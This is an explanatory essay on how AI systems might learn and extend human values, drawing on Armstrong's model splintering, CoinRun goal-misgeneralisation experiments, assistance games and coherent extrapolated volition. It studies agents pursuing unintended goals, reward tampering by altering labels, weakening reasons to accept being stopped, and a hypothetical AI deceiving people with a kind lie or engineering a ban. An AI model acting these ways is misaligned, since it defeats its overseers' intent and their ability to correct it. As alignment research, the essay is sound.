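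Miriam's choice is ambiguous in the same way. If the assistant assumes that the needle has a value of −1 to her and that she expects the vaccine to lower her risk of flu by 0.1, it can infer that avoiding flu is worth more than 10 to her. Without these assumptions, it can't rule out that she just enjoys visiting the clinic. As with the airport queue, a learned reward can treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because the learned reward gave the rung credit for what came after it.

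People can also come to value a means as an end. Sotala suggests that people come to value situations associated with past rewards for their own sake. Ana may love running now, though she started it to stay fit. If a pill gave her the same fitness, an assistant that still treated running as just a means to fitness would wrongly predict that she would stop.

Some values may never have been a means to anything. Suppose Ana gives money every year to protect tigers, although she never expects to see one. If the assistant assumed she wanted tigers to survive for the sake of something else, such as wildlife films, it might conclude that good footage would make up for their extinction. Even if it correctly treats the survival of tigers as an intrinsic value, the formula doesn't predict whether she would mind losing a species of deep-sea worm. Her sense of similarity may be more useful. She might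 see the worm as another species that would be gone for ever, or she might care about tigers because they are magnificent, in which case she may not mind losing the worm.

The proposal's reach therefore depends on how many separate intrinsic values people have. It saves the most work if there are few, but it doesn't require everything to reduce to pleasure and pain. De Font-Reaulx lists tigers, fast cars, freedom of speech and a proof of Fermat's last theorem as things with no obvious common source of value. He argues that human values are more orderly than they look, but doesn't trace these examples to anything more basic.

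### When the causal links change

New technology can change what causes what. Suppose a drug stops flu from putting anyone in bed. Miriam still dislikes the needle and would still hate a week in bed, but the flu vaccine no longer protects her from one. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) offers a method for working out which values to revise in such cases. The method draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and gives every outcome a local value, which is what the outcome adds once its direct effects are known. The value of all the outcomes together is the sum of their local values.

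The drug stops flu from causing a week in bed, so only the local value of flu needs to be re-estimated. The values of the needle (−1) and the week in bed (−100) don't change. If flu without the week in bed turns out to be worth about 0, vaccination is now worth about −1.

This structure also reduces the number of questions a learner has to ask. Twenty yes-or-no outcomes produce more than a million combinations to value. If each outcome has at most three direct effects, Vassend's upper limit on the number of questions is 20 × 2⁴, or 320.

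The method works only if the graph includes every effect that two outcomes share. Someone may reasonably value orange juice independently of their medicine until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. They then have to add the side effect to the graph and revise the values of its causes. With a new technology, people may discover such effects only after they start using it, and sometimes the concepts in the graph also stop applying. If Miriam is wrong about the vaccine, the formula predicts what she will want, which may differ from what she would want if she knew the facts.

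### Tests so far

Nobody appears to have tested de Font-Reaulx's proposal at scale on people's values. He wrote that he knew of no Bayesian method of inverse reinforcement learning that included a hierarchy of values. An earlier version of the proposal won a $5,000 prize, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reproduces his summary of its limits. He said that the ideas were not yet a practical solution and that they relied on empirical claims that could easily be false, such as those about how accurately people predict one another's values. John Wentworth, one of the judges, found the idea interesting but thought the paper did little to develop it technically. Vassend has since supplied some of the missing mathematics, but as a standard for rational values, without testing whether people's values meet it. Vassend also suggests using this standard to narrow down the candidates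 in inverse reinforcement learning, which remains to be done.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to an experiment, though it studies the preferences of language models. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. One starting situation might lead to the good outcome 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The researchers checked whether rewards for the final outcomes alone could explain how much a model preferred each starting situation. The more capable the model, the better these rewards explained its preferences. The probabilities were given, whereas Ana's assistant would have to work out what she believes.

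To test the formula directly on people, researchers could ask them about some of their values and their beliefs about cause and effect. They could then use the formula to predict people's attitudes to things they had never considered, such as a vaccine for an invented disease, and compare the predictions with their answers. Researchers would also need a prediction based on similar people's answers to familiar questions, to find out whether knowing someone's reasons makes the predictions more accurate.

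## Extending values when familiar concepts break down

Miriam's assistant could predict what she would think of a vaccine for a new virus because it could describe the virus in familiar terms such as fever and a lost sense of smell. Sometimes familiar terms no longer clearly apply. Suppose Ana likes to answer messages from friends quickly and in her own words, so her assistant interrupts her evening whenever one arrives. Then her friend Maya gets an assistant that sends birthday greetings from Maya's account while Maya is asleep. Ana's assistant has to decide whether one of these greetings counts as a message from a friend.

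Until now, Maya had written every message that came from her account, so the assistant had no reason to distinguish messages from her account from messages she wrote. Ana still wants to hear from her friends, but "hearing from a friend" could now mean either one. In AXRP's *18* (2022), a podcast interview, Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for this situation, in which the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. He uses "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the new situation in an acceptable way.

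### How a goal splinters

Armstrong describes a world model as a set of features, with probabilities for the values they can take. A goal is a function of those features. The assistant's old model has a single feature for a message from Maya, and its goal gives 1 point for each one that Ana answers herself. The new model has two features. The first, a, is 1 if the message came from Maya's account, and the second, w, is 1 if Maya wrote it. The goal now needs a new definition, and a whole family of definitions fits the past:

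Value of answering = λa + (1 − λ)w, for any λ from 0 to 1

Both features were 1 for every old message, so all these definitions give the old messages a value of 1. An automated greeting has a = 1 and w = 0, so its value is λ, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

Ana's commute left the weights on scenery and fare undetermined in much the same way. But the assistant could have asked her about them in advance because it already had separate features for the two. It could not have asked about automated greetings while its model had one feature for both facts.

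New features don't always cause trouble. If the assistant learns to tell whether Maya typed a message on her phone or her laptop, Ana's goal carries over unchanged. Armstrong puts cases like this at one end of a scale, along with a car repainted in a new colour. Changes to the whole picture of what the world consists of are at the other end. A goal splinters when several natural redefinitions disagree about cases that could really occur, or when no redefinition seems natural.

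The word "natural" matters because contrived rules can also fit the past perfectly. If Maya has never written on 3 March, one such rule counts all her messages except those sent on that date. A machine needs some preference for simple definitions to exclude such rules, but Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem gives reason to doubt that simplicity alone leads to the right values.

A concept can have one successor or several. The concept of energy from before relativity has one clear successor, the slightly different concept that physicists used afterwards. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the quantity that physicists define and the feeling of hot or cold. Armstrong's favourite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He counts this as a successful extrapolation, although it goes well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. However, the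 people who now call it a success already hold the extended value. Physicists can check a new concept of energy against measurements, but there is no comparable test for equality.

### Why a goal can't simply drop a concept

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, builds an argument on this difference. A system that only has to predict and influence the world can drop any concept that has stopped being useful. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things depend on a special force, and their predictions improved. But suppose a machine with the goal of preventing suffering learns to predict what people do from the activity of their neurons, and no longer needs the concept of suffering to do so. If it drops the concept, its goal no longer refers to anything.

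The machine therefore has to find what in its new model should replace suffering, and there may be more than one candidate. Some patients who take morphine say they still feel pain but no longer mind it. A machine that equates suffering with the sensation would keep treating these patients, while one that equates it with distress would stop. If the machine chooses wrongly, it may never detect the mistake, because its predictions can all be correct even with a bad definition of suffering.

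Armstrong concludes that extending values is strictly harder than extending a predictive model. This seems right about suffering, but people do sometimes drop a concept from their values. Villagers who wanted to protect their children from witches can abandon that goal once they learn that witches don't exist, and still want what the goal was for, which is that their children be safe. To drop the concept safely, a machine would have to know that the villagers cared about witches only because they feared harm to their children.

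### A classifier and a game in which the features came apart

A standard example of this failure is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow, so it learned to label any picture with a light background a wolf. Armstrong accepts that a well-trained modern system would probably avoid the mistake, because it would have seen enough wolves and dogs on all kinds of ground. He doesn't count this as generalising beyond the data, since the extra photographs bring the hard cases into the training distribution. The distinction doesn't matter for sorting photographs, but it does for predicting Ana's reactions to automated greetings, because nobody could have collected examples of them before such greetings existed.

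An agent that relies on the wrong feature can do more damage than a classifier that does the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

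This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In training, going right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

More varied training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Spreading the cheese over a larger region helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Designers also need to know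 which feature to vary for this remedy to work.

In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extras. Like the assistant that kept Ana in the airport queue, it had learned to treat a means as an end.

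### Noticing that a situation is new in a way that matters

Armstrong's 2026 research programme divides value generalisation into three parts. A system has to notice that it is outside its training distribution in a way that matters for values, choose the features to use there, and reach a good decision. It then repeats the process to criticise and improve the decision, with help from people.

Almost every situation is new in some way, so an assistant that stopped whenever something was new would be useless. One method is to keep several definitions of the goal and check whether they imply different actions. They imply the same action for messages from Maya's new laptop, so the assistant can carry on as before, but different actions for the automated greeting, so it should be careful there.

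A common way to get several definitions is to train an ensemble of reward models. Developers train several networks on the same human comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and treat disagreement between their scores as a warning. If five models score an action at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.7, but a cautious system might use the lowest score, 0.2, or ask a person.

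However, the models can all make the same mistake. If each model is wrong about 10 per cent of new cases and the errors are independent, all five are wrong together only once in 100,000 cases. If the errors all come from the same gap in the data, all five can be wrong together in one case out of ten, and their agreement makes the mistake look safe. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved the same way when retrained from different random starting points, so an ensemble of CoinRun agents trained like this would probably agree about running past the coin.

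Disagreement between candidates can be useful even when all of them are wrong. In the CoinRun agent, the component that chose actions had learned to move right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location. Neither had learned to value the coin, but a conflict between them could have warned the designers that something was wrong.

Even a good detector may interrupt people too often. Suppose Ana's assistant makes 1,000 decisions a month, and 20 of them are new in a way that matters. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will interrupt her 67 times, 49 of them unnecessarily. After a few weeks she may start approving everything without reading it.

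### Choosing the concepts that apply

Once the assistant has noticed that something is wrong, it has to find out which features that occurred together in training no longer do. Armstrong explains the difficulty on AXRP with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero", and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in the picture is also a feature that a classifier could use. The classifier can't learn from the labelled pictures which of these hundreds of features to keep separate.

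New pictures without labels can help show which features the classifier should separate. If some of them show a zero above a one, it should treat the top and bottom digits as different features. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is useful to separate the left and right halves. The new pictures don't show which feature the label was meant to follow in either case, so someone still has to decide that.

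Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this idea to the coin game. They contrast ordinary ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, with their own approach, diversification, which produces models that rely on different features and then selects one. One earlier method produces such models by penalising them when their predictions on unlabelled data carry information about one another. All the models must fit the labelled examples, but the penalty favours different predictions on the unlabelled ones.

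The agent first learned from normal levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The agent could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each and ask which was correct.

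Unless people are asked which interpretation of a goal they intend, the training method determines by accident which one an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to go to a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training made colour a better interpretation than shape, so whether this was a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things.

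The way someone describes a situation can also hide the right concept. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to refute him. Armstrong gave Claude 5 Fable, a language model, a disguised version in which a man grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. The model's response linked the scene to the old story but still treated the fellow as a person rather than a chicken. This is only one example, Armstrong admits that he worded it to mislead, and many human readers would probably make the same mistake. But carefully chosen details can also mislead an assistant about more serious things, for instance by making an exploitative job sound like an opportunity.

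### Reaching a verdict

With two possible reward functions, the CoinRun agent could try to satisfy both or ask a person to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues tested both options on 50,000 levels and compared the results with those of a normally trained agent and a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
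| Agent with standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE agent maximising the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the reward function | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small advantage over the simple program may come only from avoiding monsters and obstacles. One answer from a person raised the result of averaging by more than 6 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, leaving the coin behind, while the ACE agent went back to get it.

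Extra practice may explain part of the difference, because the ACE agent trained in the new levels, using its own estimated reward, and the standard agent did not. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The result is hard for other researchers to check because ACE is proprietary. The game was also a simple test, with two hypotheses that a person could tell apart at a glance.

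Averaging also suits this game unusually well, because an agent can often both get the coin and reach the right-hand end. But Ana's assistant can't both answer a greeting itself and leave it for her. It might do better to treat the problem as an assistance game, a framework developed by Stuart Russell and colleagues in which a person and a machine have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and learn from the person's behaviour.

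If Ana cares only about messages that Maya wrote (λ = 0), having the assistant answer the greeting saves her some time, which is worth 2. If she thinks anything from Maya's account deserves a personal reply (λ = 1), an automatic answer would embarrass her and be worth −10. Leaving the greeting for her is worth 0, and asking her what she prefers lowers the value of the outcome by 1.

If the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that λ is 0, answering has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. Asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, because the assistant will then answer only if she approves. It should therefore ask. It should answer without asking if the probability is above 90 per cent, and leave the greeting for her if it is below 50 per cent. If it expects 20 similar greetings and one question would settle them all, asking is better than answering until the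 assistant is 99.5 per cent sure that λ is 0.

By the same reasoning, the machine has reason to let a person stop it, since someone who tries to stop it probably knows that it is about to make a mistake. That reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more certain, even if it is wrong. If an ensemble with a shared error put the probability at 99.9 per cent, the assistant would answer Maya's greetings without asking, and Ana might only hear about it from an offended friend.

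The assistant could also ask the wrong question. Perhaps Ana cares whether Maya chose to send the greeting, not who wrote it. She wants to reply if Maya told her assistant to write to Ana in particular, but not if the assistant writes to everyone in Maya's address book. A question that offers only "Maya's account" and "Maya's own words" as answers leaves out the concept that matters to Ana. An open-ended conversation would be more likely to reveal it, if Ana has a settled view at all.

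### Are most alignment failures the same failure?

Armstrong claims that most failures of AI alignment are failures of value generalisation. In one of his toy examples, which he describes on AXRP, a machine learns from photographs of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on these labels. Later it becomes able to change the text in the images, so it can produce an unsmiling face with the word "happy" on it. This is a simple form of reward tampering, in which a machine interferes with the signal meant to measure its performance. Armstrong treats it as splintering, because the expression and the text always went together until the machine became able to separate them.

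Many other failures fit the same description. Social media companies used the length of a visit to measure what people wanted, and the measure became less reliable once the companies tried to maximise it. Armstrong argues that even a narrow safety precaution depends on extending values properly. For example, a machine that is indifferent to being switched off won't resist, but it might melt down the off switch for the metal. To prevent this, its designers would have to teach it what the switch is for. He concludes that researchers probably can't divide alignment into smaller problems and solve them separately.

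One objection is that these failures may share a description but need different remedies. A programmer could stop a machine from changing its labels by storing them out of its reach, without teaching it anything about happiness. An assistant that books Ana a hotel despite correctly predicting she will hate it needs a different goal, not a better understanding of her values.

Armstrong's reply to the hotel case is that designers should build the extension of values explicitly into a machine's goals, so that it pursues the extended values instead of merely knowing about them. This would solve the problem if it worked, but including the problem in the definition of value generalisation doesn't make it easier to solve. Armstrong acknowledges that treating all these problems as one is a judgement call, and says the best test is to try the project and see whether it succeeds quickly or splits into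 unrelated problems.

So far, he has reported that ACE worked on CoinRun and on a recreation of the parable about tanks and cloudy skies. In both, a visible feature happened to accompany the intended one during training. Success against reward tampering by a capable agent would be much stronger evidence that the problems belong together.

### Do language models lack the ability?

Armstrong also claims that current language models lack "strong generalisation" and will probably not develop it. He uses the term for the mix of abilities that lets people plan in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks only humans have it and that they use it largely without conscious thought, which would explain why written reasoning doesn't teach it to machines.

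There is a good case against this, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and how they argue over new cases. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models usually recognised which action fitted a named value. Models can also often understand the spirit of a request. When a hypothetical child asked one model how to find the farm where the family dog had gone to live, it suggested asking their parents. A current model would probably notice that Maya's greeting was automated, and could sensibly discuss whether Ana would mind.

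Recent models also do well on a lot of unfamiliar work. They complete long software projects and solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they can't simply be repeating answers from their training data. Armstrong's usual reply is that models learn to pass tests through simpler patterns, and that human experts and engineers keep them on track. This may be true of particular tests, but nobody could refute the claim if every success counted as evidence that the training data covered the task. A fair test would fix in advance what a model may learn from. Armstrong says his benchmarks should control this, as the CoinRun experiment did.

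Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about values, because a model can check a proof and try again if it fails. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also doubts that knowledge of human values will be enough for a superintelligent system. It accepts that a model such as Claude behaves fairly like a human today. But if further training made the model superintelligent, it would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave. That process differs from people reflecting on their values, and it might lead to different conclusions. This is a reason for caution about very powerful future systems, though current models could still be good at everyday cases like Ana's.

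Armstrong's programme doesn't depend on his claim about language models. If he is wrong and the models are learning to generalise well, he thinks the work becomes more urgent, because developers would have less time to build good values into them.

### A method that would also make machines more capable

Armstrong concedes that research on value generalisation would increase AI capabilities. To extend a goal such as making people smile, a machine has to learn how smiles relate to happiness, hormones and what people say about their feelings, and recognise when those links break. The same skills would help it pursue almost any other goal in an unfamiliar environment. He expects capabilities research to contribute little to value generalisation, since a machine can become better at predicting the world without learning which of its new concepts people care about.

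He still wants the research to happen early, while systems are weaker and easier to control. In the longer term, he hopes for "prealigned" machines, whose moral concepts develop together with their knowledge of the world. Suppose a criminal asks such a machine to polish some emails without saying they are fraudulent. It might help at first, but as it learned more, it would realise that people were losing money and refuse. The criminal would have to keep it ignorant, which would make it less useful.

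This works only if the machine extends its moral concepts correctly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a better understanding of how the world works can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. A project that got a machine to extend its predictive concepts correctly but not its moral ones could therefore do more harm than one that failed at both.

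Because the research could be dangerous, Armstrong thinks a company would be better placed than an academic group to keep it private and control who uses it. He proposes that an independent ethics board should own the company's intellectual property and be able to block its use. But he points out that the board would have little power if employees were ready to leave and continue the work at a partner organisation. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in the method, including cases where it had extended a value wrongly.

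## Where people have no settled view to learn

Once Ana has thought about Maya's automated greetings, she can probably tell her assistant whether she wants to answer them. In stranger situations she may have no view, and then even an assistant that knew everything about her could not predict one.

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains an AI to run it, using examples of business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to work as personal assistants and companions. It gives prototypes to the shareholders. Then, as the AI planned, the public objects, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders own the only such bears in the world. The bears are good listeners and run their owners'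 social media accounts so well that the owners gain status, which the AI also planned.

The AI's designers could at least estimate whether the bears make up for the lost shares. It is harder to say whether anyone should make such bears. They have something in common with pets, servants and other uses of human tissue, and these comparisons support different answers. Armstrong says he could support or oppose the plan, depending on the details. But he doesn't think every answer is equally open, since people rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is right.

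In another of Armstrong's examples, someone engineers humanlike beings who want above all to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Many people believe both that they should respect what others want and that slavery is wrong, but they have never had to choose between the two, as they would here.

Suppose Ana owns shares in the company, and her assistant has to accept or refuse a bear for her. It could work out what she would want after long reflection, or help her discover a view she may already have. It could also follow her views about how to settle unclear cases, or follow a standard for how assistants should behave. Whichever it does, it matters that Ana might reach a different answer if she considered the same things in a different order, and that the assistant might influence the answer it is supposed to learn from her.

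### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has given him what he asked for but hasn't helped him. Fred would choose box B if he knew what was in it, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition".

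Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's volition, worked out much further than in Fred's case. This volition is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The wish to be better people matters if, say, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve out of hatred but justifies it with an argument. If Fred would reject the plan once he no longer felt the hatred, it isn't part of his volition. The proposal also includes people's influence on one another, because nobody's views develop in isolation.

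Philosophers had already developed ideal-advisor theories, which hold that a person's good depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would advise. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines a broader family of views, in which something is valuable to people because idealised versions of them would value it.

More knowledge might settle Ana's case. If her only worry is that the bear suffers, and it turns out to feel nothing, she can accept it. But if it has faint wishes that nobody satisfies, she could know every fact about it and still have to decide how much those wishes matter.

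Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread means the person's volition is hard to predict, as when Ana might go either way. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when she would complain whether the assistant accepted or refused the bear. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. As any of these increases, the case for doing something should weaken much faster than the case for preventing something. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, an AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying all of it. When the extrapolation is too chaotic, an early system should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

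For humanity as a whole, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want that prevented, but should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree about them. The strength of people's wishes counts as well as their number, so a few people who care a great deal about animals could outweigh many who care only slightly about using them.

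Rules for combining people's wishes can go badly wrong. Suppose everyone's idealised selves bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Suppose 99 per cent would create a future worth 1 to everyone else, and the remaining 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100. For the majority, the expected value of failing to agree is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. A future worth 0 to them would be slightly better, so they would have reason to let the 1 per cent have everything in exchange for not creating hell. Arbital credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg, and Yudkowsky accepts it as a decisive reason not to use this rule.

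### When the order of reflection changes the answer

Suppose Ana hears two comparisons. One likens the bear to a pet, which counts 2 in favour of accepting it, and the other likens it to a servant with no choice about serving, which counts 3 against. She gives full weight to the comparison she hears first, but half weight to anything that goes against the view she has just formed. If she hears about pets first, she ends up at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and accepts the bear. If she hears about servants first, she ends up at −3 + 1 = −2 and refuses, even though she has the same information.

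If the comparison with servants counted for more than 4, she would refuse in either order. The assistant could therefore simulate both orders and rely on the result only when both give the same one. Ten comparisons would have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so it would have to try a sample of them. Yudkowsky's proposal handles disagreement in a similar way, by leaving options open where people's development could go in several directions.

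Some influences are harder to classify than a biased order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may think it brainwashes people, while someone who has may think it taught them something. Asking readers afterwards doesn't settle the question, because egoists will approve of the process that made them egoists. Even someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

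A better warning sign is that a method of persuasion would have worked for any message. Even this test isn't reliable, since people would have loved whichever town they grew up in, and that doesn't make their love for it suspect.

Carlsmith also doubts that people should defer to very distant versions of themselves. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to create a world of tiny mirrored machines and can't explain why to an ordinary human. The present Carlsmith can see the appeal of a world full of happy puppies, but he has no obvious way to tell whether this other self has understood something valuable or gone badly wrong.

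An AI that works out people's volition in a simulation doesn't have to steer anyone directly, but its designers must decide how the simulated people learn, argue and change. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions could lead to different final answers, each correct by its own standards. He was also still looking for a way to prevent the infinite regress that arises because the AI's answer would help shape the future whose values it was meant to consult.

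One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. This protects against obvious disasters but might also block improvements. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether to abolish slavery if doing so led to such marriages. Arbital does not recommend the proposal for a first superintelligent AI, partly because terms such as "know more" are hard to teach a machine.

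### Discovering a value or forming one

Perhaps Ana already has a view about the bears but hasn't discovered it. People often talk about their values as things they discover. Someone may say that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer but found the work dull, or that she used to chase promotions only because everyone around her did. On this account, feelings such as pleasure and disgust are evidence about a person's values, which she can weigh like any other evidence.

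Suppose Ana feels uneasy when she holds the bear. She may object to how the company made it, or she may be squeamish about living tissue. Say each has an independent probability of 1/2, and she feels uneasy if at least one is true. Given her unease, the probability that she objects is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. If she then remembers that she is squeamish about raw liver too, squeamishness is enough to explain the feeling, and the probability that she objects falls back to 1/2.

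This calculation makes the normative assumption that squeamishness isn't one of Ana's values, and her feelings can't establish that. A defender of this account can reply that useful quantities are often slightly uncertain. In a statistical model of a gas, even knowing the speed of every particle leaves some doubt about the temperature. But that doubt is tiny, and nobody knows how large it would be for Ana's values.

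A more basic objection is that desires may change without getting closer to anything that was there before. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's minds are too limited to contain an attitude to everything they will ever meet, so in a new situation they have to form one. She counts this as a real change in values if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or come to think that a state monopoly on force is the best protection against violence. Saying that the child held the adult's view all along in a hidden form wouldn't help anyone predict which view it was.

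People can set out to acquire a value they don't have yet. Ammann cites the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone might study fine food hoping to learn to appreciate it. Experiences such as becoming a parent can also change people's values in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. But when only the means change, as when Miriam's flu vaccine stopped protecting her, the underlying values stay the same.

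Varying the order of someone's experiences helps to show whether they discovered a view they already held or formed a new one. Suppose Ana takes the bear home for a month, comes to love it, and says she has learned something about herself. If she would have felt the same after first visiting the laboratory that made it, she may be right. If she wouldn't, the month at home helped to form her view. An assistant that suggested the month at home, knowing what would happen, would effectively have chosen her view for her.

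### Preferences about how to decide

Ana may not know what she thinks of the bears but still know how she wants to make up her mind. She might want to sleep on it, hear the best case on each side and talk to her brother. She might also tell the assistant not to choose arguments by how likely they are to persuade her. These preferences concern her other attitudes, like Frankfurt's wants about wants. An assistant that follows them has less room to steer her, because she has ruled out some ways of doing so.

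People who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree on a method for finding it. Arbital compares this to two scientists who believe in different values for the mass of an electron. Each would hate to see an AI programmed with the other's value, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence.

Arbital also considers someone whose preferences among pizza toppings are circular. He picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. A helper could explain the circle to him and find out what he would then want. If his answer depends heavily on how the helper explains it, the helper could offer all three toppings at once and let him choose. The helper then doesn't have to assume that he has a hidden favourite, and can still respect his clear preferences, such as not being poisoned.

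Preferences about methods can conflict too. Ana may want to trust her first reaction and also want to reason carefully. Carlsmith compares asking for the best way to resolve this conflict to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by voting under the best rule. Ana's preferred method may also depend on what she has recently read, or even the weather. And her views about method, like other wants about wants, don't automatically override the rest of what she wants. If her preferred way of reasoning implied that she should abandon her brother, she could reasonably conclude that the reasoning was flawed.

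Some people prefer methods that prevent them from learning. For example, someone might want to keep his current beliefs and never reconsider them. An assistant that obeyed him would preserve any mistakes in those beliefs. If it overrode him because a better-informed version of him would object, it would again be deciding what idealised people want.

A cautious person might prefer to avoid situations where it is no longer clear what her values imply. Ana's assistant could respect that preference by not buying shares in companies that make strange new beings. But sometimes every option is new. Once the bear exists, for example, refusing it also affects what happens to it.

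### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no ranking between some options. In their proposal, an AI system follows standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system negotiates and agrees on those standards. A general assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

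Such a standard might require Ana's assistant to explain how the company made the bear, present the arguments fairly and let her decide. The assistant could do this without knowing whether the bears are acceptable. A standard for company executives could require them to tell shareholders about their plans and forbid them from deliberately provoking a government ban. That standard would have ruled out the AI's plan without anyone having to settle the moral status of semi-sentient bears.

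*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also rejects the search for a hidden goal that all humanity shares. It argues that people instead have the detailed morality of their own culture. But a culture that has never met such bears may not have a norm for them, so its members would still have to make one.

The result no longer depends on the order in which Ana reflects, but it may depend on the order in which the people negotiating it vote. Suppose three equally large groups must decide whether to ban the bears, license them or sell them freely:

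| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal advocates | Ban | License | Sell freely |
| Doctors | License | Sell freely | Ban |
| Traders | Sell freely | Ban | License |

A majority prefers a ban to licensing, licensing to free sale, and free sale to a ban. If the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third will always win, so the order of the votes decides the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want agreement instead of simple aggregation, which could avoid this problem, but the groups might then agree on nothing. An AI that advised them could also influence the outcome, although people can check a public negotiation more easily than private conversations with an assistant.

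If the engineered slaves count as stakeholders in the negotiation, they will agree to their own slavery, because someone designed them to want it. If they don't count, the other parties will set standards for beings who have no say. Either way, people need some view about the slaves' status before the negotiation starts.

A fixed minimum standard might prevent the worst kinds of influence. *Position* (2026) proposes a standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these help people achieve almost any goal. It argues that developers can already check some of this, whereas coherent extrapolated volition requires them to solve the whole extrapolation problem first. An AI that followed people's extrapolated wishes might deceive them if it concluded that their idealised selves would approve of a kind lie. The minimum standard would forbid the lie regardless. Ana's assistant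 would then have to be honest about the bear, though it could still influence her by choosing which true thing to tell her first.

### Human judgement in unfamiliar conditions

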